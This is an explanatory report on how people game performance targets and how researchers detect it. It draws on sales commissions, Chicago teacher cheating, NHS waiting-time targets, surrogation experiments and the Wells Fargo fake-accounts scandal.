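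A discount can cost the salesperson who grants it little. Suppose a simplified plan pays commission of 5 per cent on the first $500,000 of sales in a quarter and 10 per cent on the rest. Two $500,000 deals earn the salesperson $50,000 in total if they close in separate quarters, but $75,000 if they close in the same quarter. To get the second customer to sign early, the salesperson offers 10 per cent off. The discount costs the firm $50,000 in revenue and the salesperson $5,000 in commission, but the salesperson still earns $20,000 more than if the deals had closed in separate quarters.

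Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, estimated this loss at a leading software vendor. *The Cost of Comp Plans* (Kwak, 2014) describes the data as covering nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years. The average deal was worth about $350,000, either before or after a discount that averaged more than 30 per cent. For each deal, Larkin worked out how much more or less the salesperson would have earned if it had closed a quarter earlier or later. He found that salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing the deal paid them more, and that this mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8 per cent of its revenue. According to *Sales "bunching"*, which describes Larkin's 2007 draft, that was about as much as the firm paid in commission.

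This method distinguishes gaming from an ordinary end-of-quarter rush better than totals do. Two salespeople in the same quarter face the same season and customer budgets, but they may be at different points on the commission scale and so have different reasons to hurry. Larkin also considered whether the vendor was deliberately offering lower prices to more price-sensitive customers, and found that this did not explain the results.

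It is still debatable who was responsible. A reader with 25 years in the industry replied to Kwak that executives chasing quarterly figures drive discounts more than commissions do, and that a salesperson could rarely take 30 per cent off without approval from above. Pressure from executives would explain why discounts are generally large at the end of a quarter. It doesn't explain as well why they varied with the individual salesperson's earnings, though managers who approved the discounts clearly didn't stop this. *Incentives and Gaming in a Nonlinear Compensation Scheme* found similar behaviour in car sales, where salespeople cut prices when the next sale was worth more to them.

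The 6 to 8 per cent also leaves out any benefit from the plan, because Larkin's comparison of prices can't show how much the same people would have sold under a flatter one. Kwak mentions that steep commissions might make salespeople work hard enough to make up for the lost revenue. Kwak also mentions Larkin's suggestion that such plans appeal to overconfident people, who work harder than their real chances of a large payout would justify. Managers told Larkin that they needed the plan to keep their star sellers. Kwak guessed that experienced salespeople would assume any new plan was a pay cut.

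In public services there may be no price to discount, and moving a result from one year to the next could be only bookkeeping. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, examined whether this was so using 1987 to 1989 data from the American job-training system, a large government organisation whose training agencies earned awards for the results they reported.

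When an agency reports a trainee can affect whether it wins an award. Suppose the award requires that 60 per cent of the trainees reported in a year have found jobs. An agency at 70 per cent can report a few unemployed trainees now to keep them out of next year's figures, while an agency at 58 per cent has reason to hold them back. Changing the reporting year does not in itself harm trainees, but managing the list may take staff time that would otherwise go to teaching them or finding them work.

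Courty and Marschke found that agencies chose how to report their results in order to raise their awards, and that this harmed the organisation's true goal. Steenburgh asked whether a rise in the measure was real, while Courty and Marschke asked whether managing the measure took time and money away from the service. A firm's sales could really rise while its service suffered, if its salespeople won extra orders in December by neglecting existing customers.

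### A pile-up at the line

An employer who has only a list of results can look for *bunching*, a pile-up of results right at the target. Suppose 200 people are offered the $1,000 bonus, each expecting to make about 100 sales. Luck alone would put roughly eight of them at each figure from 97 to 103. If two people make 98 sales, one makes 99 and 20 make 100, the bonus has almost certainly affected the results. The same check works for other targets, including 200 AI queries a month.

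The chart can't show how those people reached 100. Some may have spent the last evening calling customers, as the firm hoped. Others may have brought forward an April order, and one or two may have recorded sales that never happened. A manager may also have lowered a salesperson's target, say from 100 to 92, so that the salesperson landed just above it without doing anything unusual. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents’ Behavior*, studied 244 firms in which sales managers had quotas of their own. A manager close to that quota had a personal reason to keep weak salespeople and lower their targets. Benson estimated that this explained 13 to 15 per cent of the quota changes and retentions among poor performers.

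Bunching can also appear when staff cannot shift sales from one day to another. *Kinks as Goals* (Kuhn and Yu, 2021) studied small teams of shop staff in this position. Their sales bunched at the level that earned a bonus, as expected, but also at points where only the commission rate rose. Stopping makes the least sense at those points, because the next sale starts to pay more. Kuhn and Yu concluded that the teams were treating the rate increases as goals in themselves. Bunching may therefore reflect what people find satisfying as well as what they gain in money.

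The height of the pile also doesn't show how strongly people responded. Twenty people at 100 might otherwise have sold 98 or 99, in which case the bonus changed very little, or several of them might have sold only 85. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues proved a general version of this point for income tax, where earnings gather at the edges of tax bands, in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*. The amount of bunching gives no information about how sensitive people are to the tax rate unless the researcher assumes something about how incomes would otherwise have been distributed.

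A smooth chart doesn't rule out gaming either. When luck has a large effect late in the period, people trying to reach the target of 100 will overshoot or fall short, and their results will be too spread out to form a visible cluster at 100. Monthly totals can hide gaming for a different reason. If one group pulls orders forward while an equally large group holds them back, the changes cancel out in the total.

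In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke proposed checking how closely the measure and the goal move together before and after the employer starts to reward the measure. This doesn't depend on a pile-up, but it requires a separate record of the goal, such as trainees' later earnings, from both periods. They take a weaker relationship after the reward begins as a sign of gaming, and they found one in data from a public sector organisation. With a threshold, though, the test could suggest gaming where there is none. If everyone works honestly until they reach 100 and then stops, their sales figures will be too similar to track differences in anything else.

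### When a threshold is worth having

Many firms use thresholds. In a 1998 survey that Steenburgh cites, 72 per cent of firms included bonuses in their sales contracts and 58 per cent included commission. A threshold is easy to explain, and everyone can tell whether they have reached it. It can also cost the firm less than a steady rate. In the example at the start of this section, someone who expects 100 sales gains $40 from each further expected sale, and the firm expects to pay that person $500 before any extra effort. A steady rate of $40 a sale would create the same incentive but pay out $4,000. The firm could recover some of that by cutting the salary, but only until the salary reached the legal minimum or the person left.

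That saving depends on setting the threshold close to what each person can achieve. A single quota of 100 doesn't motivate someone whose territory can produce only 70. The firm Steenburgh studied set individual quotas for this reason, although a firm that keeps revising quotas based on past sales gives people a reason to hold back.

The best evidence in favour of thresholds comes from a firm where they also caused gaming. Freeman, Huang and Li, in *Nonlinear Incentives, Worker Productivity, and Firm Profits*, followed a major Chinese insurer that raised both its sales targets and the rewards for meeting them. Agents bunched their sales at the new targets and gamed the scheme in other ways, but the gain in productivity far exceeded the cost of the gaming. Kuhn and Yu also found that shop teams sold more on days when a bonus was within reach. Gaming alone is therefore not enough reason for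 an employer to abolish a threshold.

Some behavioural economists had suggested paying bonuses in advance and taking them back from anyone who missed the target, since people dislike losing money more than they enjoy gaining it. Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2020), in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, tested this at 294 car dealerships, randomly choosing which ones got bonuses early and keeping the amounts the same. Paying early reduced sales by an estimated 5 per cent, or $45 million of revenue over four months. The researchers linked the loss to a stronger incentive to game the scheme. If they are right, the added pressure led dealerships to put some of their effort into managing the target instead of selling cars.

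Most sales targets are round numbers set for a goal that has no natural cut-off. The firm gets almost as much from 99 sales as from 100, yet it pays $1,000 for the difference. But some goals do have a cut-off. A crate that reaches the dock ten minutes after the ship has sailed is no more useful than one that arrives the next day, so a reward for nearly catching the ship would gain the employer nothing. Once a crate cannot get there in time, the employer should want workers to give up rushing to load it.

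## How much has gaming cost in schools and hospitals run by targets?

Nobody has added up the harm gaming does to public services as a whole, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since the best-hidden cases leave little trace. Researchers have instead asked how much of a particular improvement was real. A school's test scores can rise because pupils have learned more, because staff have gamed the scores, or both. Hospital waiting times can likewise fall through faster care, gaming, or both.

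One method is to compare the rewarded measure with an unrewarded measure of the same thing. Suppose reading scores rise by 10 points on the test used to set a school's funding, but by 4 points on a similar test with no consequences. About 4 points then look like better reading, and the other 6 come from something that helps only on the first test, which could be drilling or altered answers. Pupils may also try less hard on a test that doesn't count, so the gap is a reason to investigate and not a direct estimate of gaming.

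The other method is to look for patterns that honest work would be unlikely to produce, such as sales bunched at a quota. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) describes a 1996 case at Stratfield, an award-winning elementary school in Connecticut. Its answer sheets had up to five times as many erasures as those of other schools in the district, and 89 per cent of them replaced a wrong answer with a right one. When the pupils retook the test, they scored significantly lower.

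### Altered answers in Chicago

Jacob and Levitt used both methods on Chicago's public schools, with every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 8 gave on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills from 1993 to 2000. They were looking for teachers or administrators who had changed pupils' answers, supplied answers during the test or taught from a copy they should not have had. They could not tell from the records which of these had happened, but all three break the rules, so they count as cheating rather than gaming.

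The first sign that a teacher had added marks was a class's scores jumping one year and falling back the next, because pupils keep most of what they learn. Jacob and Levitt ranked every class by its gain, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and calculated (this year's rank)² + (1 − next year's rank)². A typical class, ranked 0.5 both times, gets 0.5. A class with a gifted teacher might rank 0.95 and then 0.5, which gives about 1.15. A class that ranks 0.95 and then 0.05 gets about 1.8.

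The second clue was unusual patterns in a class's answers. Jacob and Levitt used each pupil's background and other test scores to predict how likely that pupil was to choose each option. They then searched each class for the block of identical answers least likely to have arisen by chance. It is suspicious if fifteen weak pupils all get the last five questions right, but not if ten bright pupils all get the first five right, since tests usually start with easy questions. They also checked how similar the answers in a class were overall, whether that similarity was confined to certain questions, and whether pupils missed easy questions while getting hard ones right.

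Either clue can appear without cheating. A good class may have a bad year afterwards, and pupils whose teacher spent weeks on one topic will share many right answers. But in classes that were unlikely to have cheated, the two clues were almost unrelated. If a tenth of 1,000 honest classes had suspicious score swings and a tenth had suspicious answers, about ten would have both by coincidence. If 50 classes had both, at least 40 of them would need another explanation.

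Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classes each year. The true figure is probably higher, because their method missed many moderate cases when they altered answers in the data themselves, and it could not detect teachers who allowed extra time. The method seems to raise few false alarms, since it found little cheating when they shuffled pupils into random, imaginary classes.

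*Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes the most convincing check, in which the school system retested more than 100 classes in spring 2002 under conditions that kept teachers from interfering. Scores fell sharply in the classes that the method had flagged for likely cheating, while classes not under suspicion kept their gains.

Cheating also varied with the incentives. New leaders raised the stakes of the test in 1996, above all for low-achieving pupils, and cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in others. It was less common in mixed-grade classes, where pupils sat two different tests at once and cheating took more effort, and in classes with more pupils whose scores did not count. This pattern would be hard to explain if the cheating came only from a fixed number of teachers who would have cheated under any system.

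The effect on the city's average was probably small. In one suspect class in Jacob and Levitt's paper, pupils gained 1.7 school years in a single year instead of the normal one. If scores in one class in 20 were inflated by the extra 0.7, the citywide average would rise by only about 0.035 of a school year. Most of the harm would fall on pupils in those classes, whose scores hid how much help they needed, and on honest teachers, who looked worse by comparison. The estimate also leaves out legal ways to raise scores. Other studies that Jacob and Levitt cite found that teachers moved time away from untested material and schools placed more children in special education.

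### Star ratings in the English health service

From 2001 the British government published a star rating for every organisation in England's National Health Service (NHS). The ratings were based on about 50 kinds of target, of which a few mattered most. Managers could lose their jobs over poor results. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called the system "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet planning.

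The reported improvements were large. The share of patients spending more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by spring 2004, although more people were coming. Since 1996, ambulance services had been expected to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 per cent. After this became a key target for the star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70 per cent. By March 2003 almost nobody in England was waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10 per cent of waiting patients in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings.

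Some of this was falsification. If ambulance crews record response times honestly, the number of calls at each minute should fall gradually after six or seven minutes. At some services it spiked at the eight-minute limit and then dropped, and inspectors found that a third of services had "corrected" times to bring them under the limit. Auditors also found that nine hospital organisations had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. The causes ranged from junior staff following a mistaken procedure to what looked like deliberate manipulation.

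Hospitals also gamed the targets without recording anything untrue. Some kept patients in ambulances outside A&E until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entering. Others met a 12-hour limit on waiting for a bed by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations while the government was measuring A&E waits. Emergency patients did get faster care in those weeks, partly because other patients had to wait longer for their operations.

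The worst documented harm came from neglecting care that had no target. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count towards its rating. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, and this figure is likely an undercount.

Patient surveys give a second measure of A&E waits. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 per cent of patients spent less than four hours there, but only 77 per cent of patients said so. Patients may misjudge the time, and some hospitals had poor systems for recording it, so gaming may not explain the whole 19-point gap. But the survey figure had been 69 per cent two years earlier. If the two surveys are comparable, waits got shorter on a measure that hospitals weren't rewarded for, though the official figures probably made them look shorter than they were.

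Bevan and Hood concluded that a significant minority of organisations gamed or misreported, between 7 and 33 per cent in the studies they cited, and that "we do not know" how much of the improvement was genuine. Hospitals and ambulance services supplied much of the data on which the government rated them, and nobody audited it systematically. Bevan and Hood suspected that ministers preferred not to look. They still wanted to repair the targets, with random inspections and proper audits, because they thought the practical alternatives had serious problems too. Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's work, later wrote that there was "no doubt" the approach had brought down English waiting times. That is compatible with the harm in the eye clinic, where patients were harmed by delays that no target covered.

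### The four-hour target and deaths

The strongest evidence that a gamed target can still do good comes from the same A&E limit some years later. From 2004 English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 per cent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, a requirement lowered to 95 per cent in 2010. In 2011–12 a hospital that missed the target in any week owed about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it earned on average for treating one.

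Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied 24.7 million visits to 184 A&E departments between April 2011 and March 2013. They had no untreated group for comparison, because the target covered the whole country and nobody had kept systematic records of waits before it. Instead they used bunching, the pile-up of departures just before four hours. They assumed that the target did not affect stays of less than three hours or more than about six and a half, fitted a smooth curve to those stays, and used it to estimate when the other patients would have left without the target.

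People who stay longer in A&E tend to be sicker, so hurrying some of them through before the deadline raises the death rate among those who leave before it, even if the target harms nobody. Suppose 80 patients who would have left in time anyway have a 2 per cent risk of dying within a month, and 20 who left early because of the target have a 4 per cent risk. If the target has no effect on deaths, the death rate for all 100 should be 2.4 per cent. If the rate is 2.1 per cent instead, the target has probably prevented some deaths. Gruber and colleagues made this comparison for deaths, admissions and costs.

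| Outcome | Estimated effect of the target |
|---|---|
| Time in A&E, all patients | 7 minutes shorter (4%) |
| Time in A&E, patients the target affected | 21 minutes shorter (8%) |
| Time in A&E, patients moved to before the deadline | 59 minutes shorter |
| Tests in A&E | 4.6% more |
| Admissions to a ward | 12% more |
| Cost of ward care over 30 days | $126 more per patient (5%) |
| Deaths within 30 days | 14% fewer |
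| Deaths within a year | 3% fewer |

The extra admissions look like gaming. Moving a patient to a ward ends the measured wait, and these admissions brought no detectable increase in procedures or days in hospital. Gruber and colleagues regarded them as placeholders, but the government still had to pay for them.

Outright falsification seems to have been rare by then. Accurately recorded times should end in each digit from 0 to 9 about equally often, and the small departures from this pattern suggested that staff had miscoded less than 1 per cent of records. This test would not detect a clerk who took exactly ten minutes off every late time. But 23 per cent of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12, and they could have avoided the penalties if the times had been easy to change. Admissions and costs also jumped at the four-hour mark, which would not happen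 if staff had altered only the times.

Either faster care or the extra admissions might have saved lives, so Gruber and colleagues looked for groups in which only one of the two changed much. Waiting times fell most for patients with the most serious diagnoses, and so did death rates, though admissions rose no more for these patients than for others. When wards were crowded, hospitals admitted fewer extra patients to meet the target, but deaths fell by about as much. Both comparisons suggest that faster care, rather than the placeholder admissions, reduced deaths.

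A 14 per cent fall in deaths is large for a 21-minute reduction in waits, even though some patients left an hour sooner. The death rate was about 0.4 percentage points lower after a month and 0.3 points lower after a year, so most of the patients saved in the first month seem to have survived the year. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, from the IFS, the research institute where Hoe and Stoye worked, puts the total at around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. Gruber and colleagues calculated a cost of $43,000 for each year of life saved, if the benefit lasted only one year and brought no later costs, which is slightly above the British benchmark they cite of $28,000 to $42,000.

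These results depend on the patients whom staff hurried being typical of those heading for a long stay. The two groups matched in age and in the share who came by ambulance. The hurried patients had slightly more previous illness, which would make the estimate too low if it had any effect. A separate study of more than five million patients, reported in Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die*, linked delays of six to eight hours to one extra death for every 82 patients. That is consistent with these results, although sicker patients may also wait longest.

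The calculation also takes hospitals' staff, computers and funding as given, so it measures the effect of the deadline and not of everything hospitals did to prepare for it. It includes only people who came to A&E, so if a hospital postponed someone's heart operation to free staff for A&E, the calculation would miss any harm to that person.

### Payments for clearing the waiting list

In 2025 the NHS began paying directly for a change in a measure. English hospitals keep a list of people waiting for planned treatment, with one entry for each referral, so a person can appear more than once. The government wanted 65 per cent of entries to be less than 18 weeks old by March 2026, as a step towards 92 per cent in 2029. Hospitals can raise this share by treating people sooner or by taking old entries off the list. Many entries should come off because they are duplicates, or because the patient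 has had private treatment or left the country.

The Guardian (2025) reported in April that hospitals would be paid for each patient they removed from their waiting lists, and that the NHS was scrapping a cap that limited payments to 5 per cent of a hospital's list. Ministers later confirmed a rate of £33 for each entry closed above an agreed baseline, and a total of £32.5 million for the year to March 2026. Their answers appear in *Repeated parliamentary attempts to obtain information on NHS waiting-list validation and removals* (2026), which the Conservative health spokesman Stuart Andrew sent to the statistics regulator. If all the money was paid at that rate, it covered about 986,000 closures above the baseline. The health department said it had no central figure for the number of entries removed through these waiting-list checks, and had not estimated whether the first round, in spring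 2025, was good value for money.

Removing a duplicate serves the goal because it makes the list more accurate and may save a wasted appointment. Removing someone who still needs an operation is gaming, or falsification if the hospital gives a false reason. The hospital could earn £33 in any of these cases. Under NHS guidance, a clinician must agree before a hospital sends a patient back to the referring doctor, and the hospital must write to everyone it removes. Ministers gave no figures on how often hospitals comply.

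The NHS met its 18-week target in March. NHS England's *"Huge moment" as the health service hits 18-week target* (2026) gave the figure as 65.3 per cent and reported record numbers of patients starting treatment or completing care. But "unreported removals", entries that disappear without a hospital reporting them as completed, rose from 261,553 in February to 351,835 in March, according to Press Association analysis in Newswav's *Government hits key NHS target to cut waiting times for patients* (2026). HSJ's *Elective target hit after spike in 'unreported removals'* reported that experts attributed most of March's improvement to this rise. Nuffield Trust's *Waiting list progress stalls after NHS 'sprint'* (2026) noted that the list grew again in April. A surge in the deadline month followed by a reversal resembles the pattern in sales at the end of a quarter, though one spring is limited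 evidence.

These removals have a plausible innocent explanation. NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026) explains that statisticians estimate them by taking the old list, adding new referrals, subtracting reported completions and comparing the result with the new list. A hospital that treats someone in January but reports it too late therefore creates an unreported removal. Such removals made up 17 per cent of all removals before the pandemic and 14 per cent since 2021, so they long predate the payments. In 2025 at least 73 per cent of them involved some hospital care, compared with at least 87 per cent of reported completions. Where hospitals had recorded a reason, 49 per cent of the patients had started treatment. But hospitals recorded a usable reason for only 113,000 of that year's roughly three million unreported removals, and figures for 2025 cannot explain a spike in March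 2026.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison. Sky News calculated in *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour* that extra unreported removals accounted for about 17 per cent of the list's swing from growth to decline. It also calculated that the list would have fallen by 110,000 instead of 330,000 without them, which makes them responsible for two thirds of the fall. The first share is much smaller because the list had been growing quickly, so the whole swing was about 1.3 million entries on these figures.

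The Office for Statistics Regulation wrote in July 2026 that the published figures do not clearly separate patients whom hospitals treated from those they removed from the list without treatment, or show who later rejoined it (Office for Statistics Regulation, 2026). The payments plainly created an incentive to remove people wrongly, but nobody has published evidence of how often that happened. Asking a random sample of removed patients whether they still need care would provide a second measure to check for wrongful removals.

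### When a gamed target does more good than harm

Judging whether a target did harm overall requires an estimate of what would have happened without it, including to the people the target leaves out. Jacob and Levitt's count of cheating classes does not show whether pupils in honest classes learned more once the test mattered. Counts of gaming also rise when auditors look harder, so a well-inspected service can appear worse than one that nobody checks.

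Suppose an ambulance service raises the share of emergencies it reaches within eight minutes from 60 to 75 per cent, and auditors find that altered times account for 5 of the 15 points. The service still reaches 10 more of every 100 emergencies within eight minutes than it did before. If it did this by moving its depots from the countryside into town, as critics alleged that some English services did, people in villages now wait longer. Whether the target saved lives depends on how much longer they wait and how many of them die, and neither figure appears in the eight-minute statistics.

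## Do people game on purpose, or lose sight of the goal?

Answer sheets and ambulance logs record what people did, but rarely what they were thinking. The insurance clerks who paid doubtful claims because overpaid patients seldom complained may have had different motives, but their monthly figures would look the same. One clerk may have known that a claim was probably wrong and paid it anyway to keep complaints down. Another may have come to believe that good claims work means few complaints. A third may once have checked every doubtful claim out of pride in the job, and stopped caring when the company began to reward a low number of complaints.

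If the company stopped rewarding low complaint counts, the three clerks would probably behave differently from one another. The one who was gaming on purpose would no longer have a reason to overpay. The one who had confused the count with the goal would keep overpaying, because it would still feel like good work. The one who had lost interest might stop overpaying but not go back to checking. Some of the most useful experiments therefore look at what people do after a financial reward ends.

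### Mistaking the measure for the goal

Accounting researchers use the term *surrogation* for acting as though a measure were the goal it stands for. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) introduced the term in *Lost in Translation*, which reports two experiments on managers' decisions. Both experiments supported their prediction that surrogation would be greater when pay depended on a single measure of a firm's strategy than when it depended on several.

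Suppose a firm wants satisfied customers and measures satisfaction with a survey. A manager can spend the budget on faster repairs or on reminding happy customers to fill in the survey, and the reminders raise the score more. A manager whose bonus depends on the score may choose the reminders just to get the bonus. Choi and colleagues therefore also removed the incentive and, in another variation, made it costly to favour the measure. People still tended to favour the measure in both cases, which is hard to explain by self-interest.

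Their explanation is that people often replace a hard question, such as "Are our customers satisfied?", with an easier one, such as "What is the score?" *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* offers some support from brain scans. Brain activity was more like that for concrete words when people read about measures, and more like that for abstract words when they read about strategic objectives. This fits the idea that measures are easier to think about, though people can find a number easier to think about without confusing it with the goal.

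Some experiments separate surrogation from gaming less well. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 online workers to make decisions as managers in a short business case. Those on performance pay favoured the measure more than those on fixed pay, whether the company in the case valued control or flexibility. But participants could earn up to $9 in total, depending on their pay scheme and their decisions, so some of them may have understood the strategy and favoured the measure to earn more.

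Deliberate gaming can also turn into surrogation. Jeremiah Bentley found in 2019 that people with a bonus on one measure first skewed their decisions towards it, then changed their beliefs about how much it mattered to the result. He thought they changed their beliefs partly to avoid the discomfort of acting against their own judgment. Letting them explain their decisions in writing reduced both effects. If this happens in real firms, a clerk who at first overpays on purpose could sincerely defend the practice a year later.

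In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that managers were less prone to surrogation (treating a measure as if it were the strategy it represents) when they had chosen the strategy themselves. Discussing the strategy with others, without choosing it, did not clearly reduce surrogation.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a deeper change, which he calls *value capture*. An institution or device offers someone a simpler version of their rich and subtle values, usually a number, and they begin to live by it. In one of his examples, a person buys a fitness tracker to become healthier and ends up pursuing the step count. A manager who surrogates has made a mistake about what a score shows, which evidence might correct. But the person with the fitness tracker may know quite well that steps and health are different, and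 still care more about the steps.

### Do demanding targets make people dishonest?

Most research on targets comes from psychologists, who call them "goals". *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) tested whether a target leads people to lie about their results. In each of seven rounds, 154 students had one minute to make as many words as they could from a set of seven letters. One group was told only to do their best. A second group had a target of nine words a round, which only about a tenth of students in a pilot had reached. A third group had the same target and earned $2 each time they met it.

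The students then checked their own work with a dictionary and ticked a box for each round to say whether they had made nine valid words. They put their workbooks and answer sheets in separate boxes, and students in the paid group took their own earnings from an envelope of cash. In a final round, each student got a unique set of letters, which let the researchers match workbooks to answer sheets without knowing whose they were.

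| Instruction | Average valid words per round | Students who overstated at least once | Share of eight-word rounds overstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 5.46 | 10.5% | 15% |
| Target of nine, no payment | 5.83 | 22.7% | 34% |
| Target of nine, $2 a round | 6.17 | 30.2% | 48% |

In this report's terms, this was falsification rather than gaming, and most of it was probably deliberate. Students had at least 25 minutes to check their work. Careless counting should have produced about as many understatements as overstatements, but in the two groups with a target, overstatements were clearly more common.

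Money does not fully explain the pattern. In the paid group, a false claim was worth $2 whether the student had made three words or eight, yet students were most likely to lie when they had just missed the target. Only one student took money for a round without claiming to have met the target, and that student took just $1. Students seem to have wanted to be able to say they had earned the money.

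The numbers are small, however. Of the 44 students with an unpaid target, 10 overstated a result, compared with 6 of the 57 with no target. That difference was statistically significant only because the researchers tested for an effect in one direction. The difference between the paid and unpaid targets was not significant, and more than two thirds of students in the paid group never overstated a result.

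Two of these researchers later wrote a much broader criticism of targets. In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) accepted that hundreds of studies had found that specific, challenging targets improve performance, but argued that enthusiasts had overstated the benefits and neglected harms such as dishonesty, narrow attention and loss of interest in the work. They thought managers should treat a target more like a prescription drug than an over-the-counter remedy. Such critics often cite the American retailer Sears, which set difficult sales targets for its car service advisers in the early 1990s. Schweitzer and colleagues report that California regulators found the shops doing unnecessary repairs 90 per cent of the time.

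Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who had developed much of the theory under attack, replied the same year that the critics relied on anecdotes and selective citation. They blamed the harm on badly chosen or badly managed targets, a danger researchers already knew about. They were right to object to the anecdotes, because a company with demanding targets and honest staff doesn't make the news, so a list of scandals cannot show how often targets lead to fraud.

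Their critics were equally right that the studies in favour of targets could miss side effects. An experiment that counts how many words people make, or how many trees they fell, will find that targets work even if participants lie or neglect something else, unless somebody checks for this. The defence that Sears chose a bad target is also little help to a manager setting one. If managers can't recognise a bad target before anyone has cheated, calling it "badly chosen" may only mean that it turned out badly.

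According to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Do aggressive goals drive unethical behavior?* (2016), David Welsh and Lisa Ordóñez found that a series of demanding targets raised effort at first, but over time left people drained and more likely to cheat. They explained this by arguing that self-control runs down with use, an idea that has since lost much of its support. Kathleen Vohs and colleagues tested it in 36 laboratories in 2021 and found almost no effect.

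*Motivated to disengage* offers another explanation, that people committed to a high target talk themselves out of their moral objections. They would still know that a record was false but no longer feel bad about it, so they would fall between the deliberate gamer and the person who has lost sight of the goal. But the students who overstated their word counts had reported no more commitment to the target than the others, which counts against this explanation.

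### Losing the wish to do the job well

The economic models discussed earlier treat a worker's interest in the job as fixed. Psychologists have doubted this since the early 1970s, when Edward Deci had students solve puzzles, paid only some of them, and then left them alone with the puzzles and some magazines. The paid students tended to spend less of their free time on the puzzles than the others.

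Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined the results of 128 such experiments in 1999. When people expected a payment or prize for doing well, their later voluntary interest in the task fell by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect. Praise increased their interest.

People who lose interest in a task after the payment ends do not necessarily work worse while they are being paid. Kim, Gerhart and Fang reviewed the evidence in 2022 and found that financial incentives improved performance on average, even when the task was interesting. Employers usually keep paying, so a firm that wants more of something it can count has little reason to worry about the puzzle experiments.

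The danger is greater for work that nobody counts, because interest in the job may be the only reason people do it. In a 2014 review of 40 years of research, Christopher Cerasoli and colleagues found that incentives predicted the quantity of people's work better than interest in the task did, while interest better predicted its quality. Much of that evidence is correlational, but it fits the multitask model.

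In the earlier example of a worker dividing eight hours between two tasks, a bonus of 50 cents an hour on one task reduced the result from 4 to about 3.6. If the bonus also halved the value the worker placed on each unit of the result, from a dollar to 50 cents, the result would fall to about 2.8, but the employer would see only more hours on the measured task.

### Wells Fargo

The American bank Wells Fargo told investors that it sold customers only what they needed. As evidence, it published the average number of its products per household, which it called the cross-sell metric. In its 2020 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the Department of Justice, the bank admitted that its retail division had pushed staff to sell large volumes, often with little regard for what customers needed.

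The pressure began with annual sales plans set by the head of the division, Carrie Tolstedt, and her senior colleagues. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors commissioned from an outside law firm, describes how managers passed that pressure down. Leaders called the targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Regional managers received daily rankings against one another. In the worst areas, senior bankers phoned their subordinates several times a day to ask about sales, and branch managers then pressured counter staff.

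Bankers had threshold rewards too. In early 2012, about nine qualifying sales a day earned a $250 quarterly bonus, 11 earned $500 and 13 earned $800. But staff who missed their targets risked a bad review, and many believed they could lose their jobs.

Leaders raised the plans nearly every year until 2013, and rarely allowed for the fake accounts in the previous year's total. If a branch opens 1,000 genuine accounts and 100 fake ones, and must then grow by 5 per cent, its new target is 1,155. An honest manager who took over would need to increase genuine sales by 15.5 per cent to meet it.

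Bank staff used the word "gaming" for all the resulting misconduct, much of which was falsification and some of which was criminal. Employees forged signatures, opened credit cards in customers' names and invented PINs to activate debit cards. Other practices were gaming in the sense used here, such as persuading customers to open second savings accounts they would never use, or holding back December's new accounts to count them in a January sales drive.

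Some employees also gamed the bank's safeguards. To discourage empty accounts, the bank gave credit only for accounts that contained money, so some employees moved a customer's own money into the new account and left it there or moved it back. The bank also surveyed customers, so some employees replaced customers' phone numbers with false ones. One branch manager's scheme led to the deletion of at least 192 numbers.

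The consumer finance regulator, the CFPB (2016), reported Wells Fargo's own estimate that between May 2011 and July 2015 its staff had opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts that customers may not have authorised. About 85,000 of these accounts had incurred fees, totalling about $2 million. The estimate of 1,534,280 is an upper-end count of suspicious accounts rather than proven fakes, and it covers only four of the 14 years of misconduct that the bank admitted. Between 2011 and 2016 the bank referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation and dismissed over 5,300, nearly all of whom worked in branches. In 2020 it paid $3 billion to settle the government's criminal and civil cases.

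Bill Tayler, one of the researchers who named surrogation, later presented the scandal as an example of it in an article with Michael Harris (summarised in NC State's *Preventing Metrics from Replacing Your Strategy*). In their view, the bank wanted lasting relationships with customers but came to treat the number of products as if it were the relationship.

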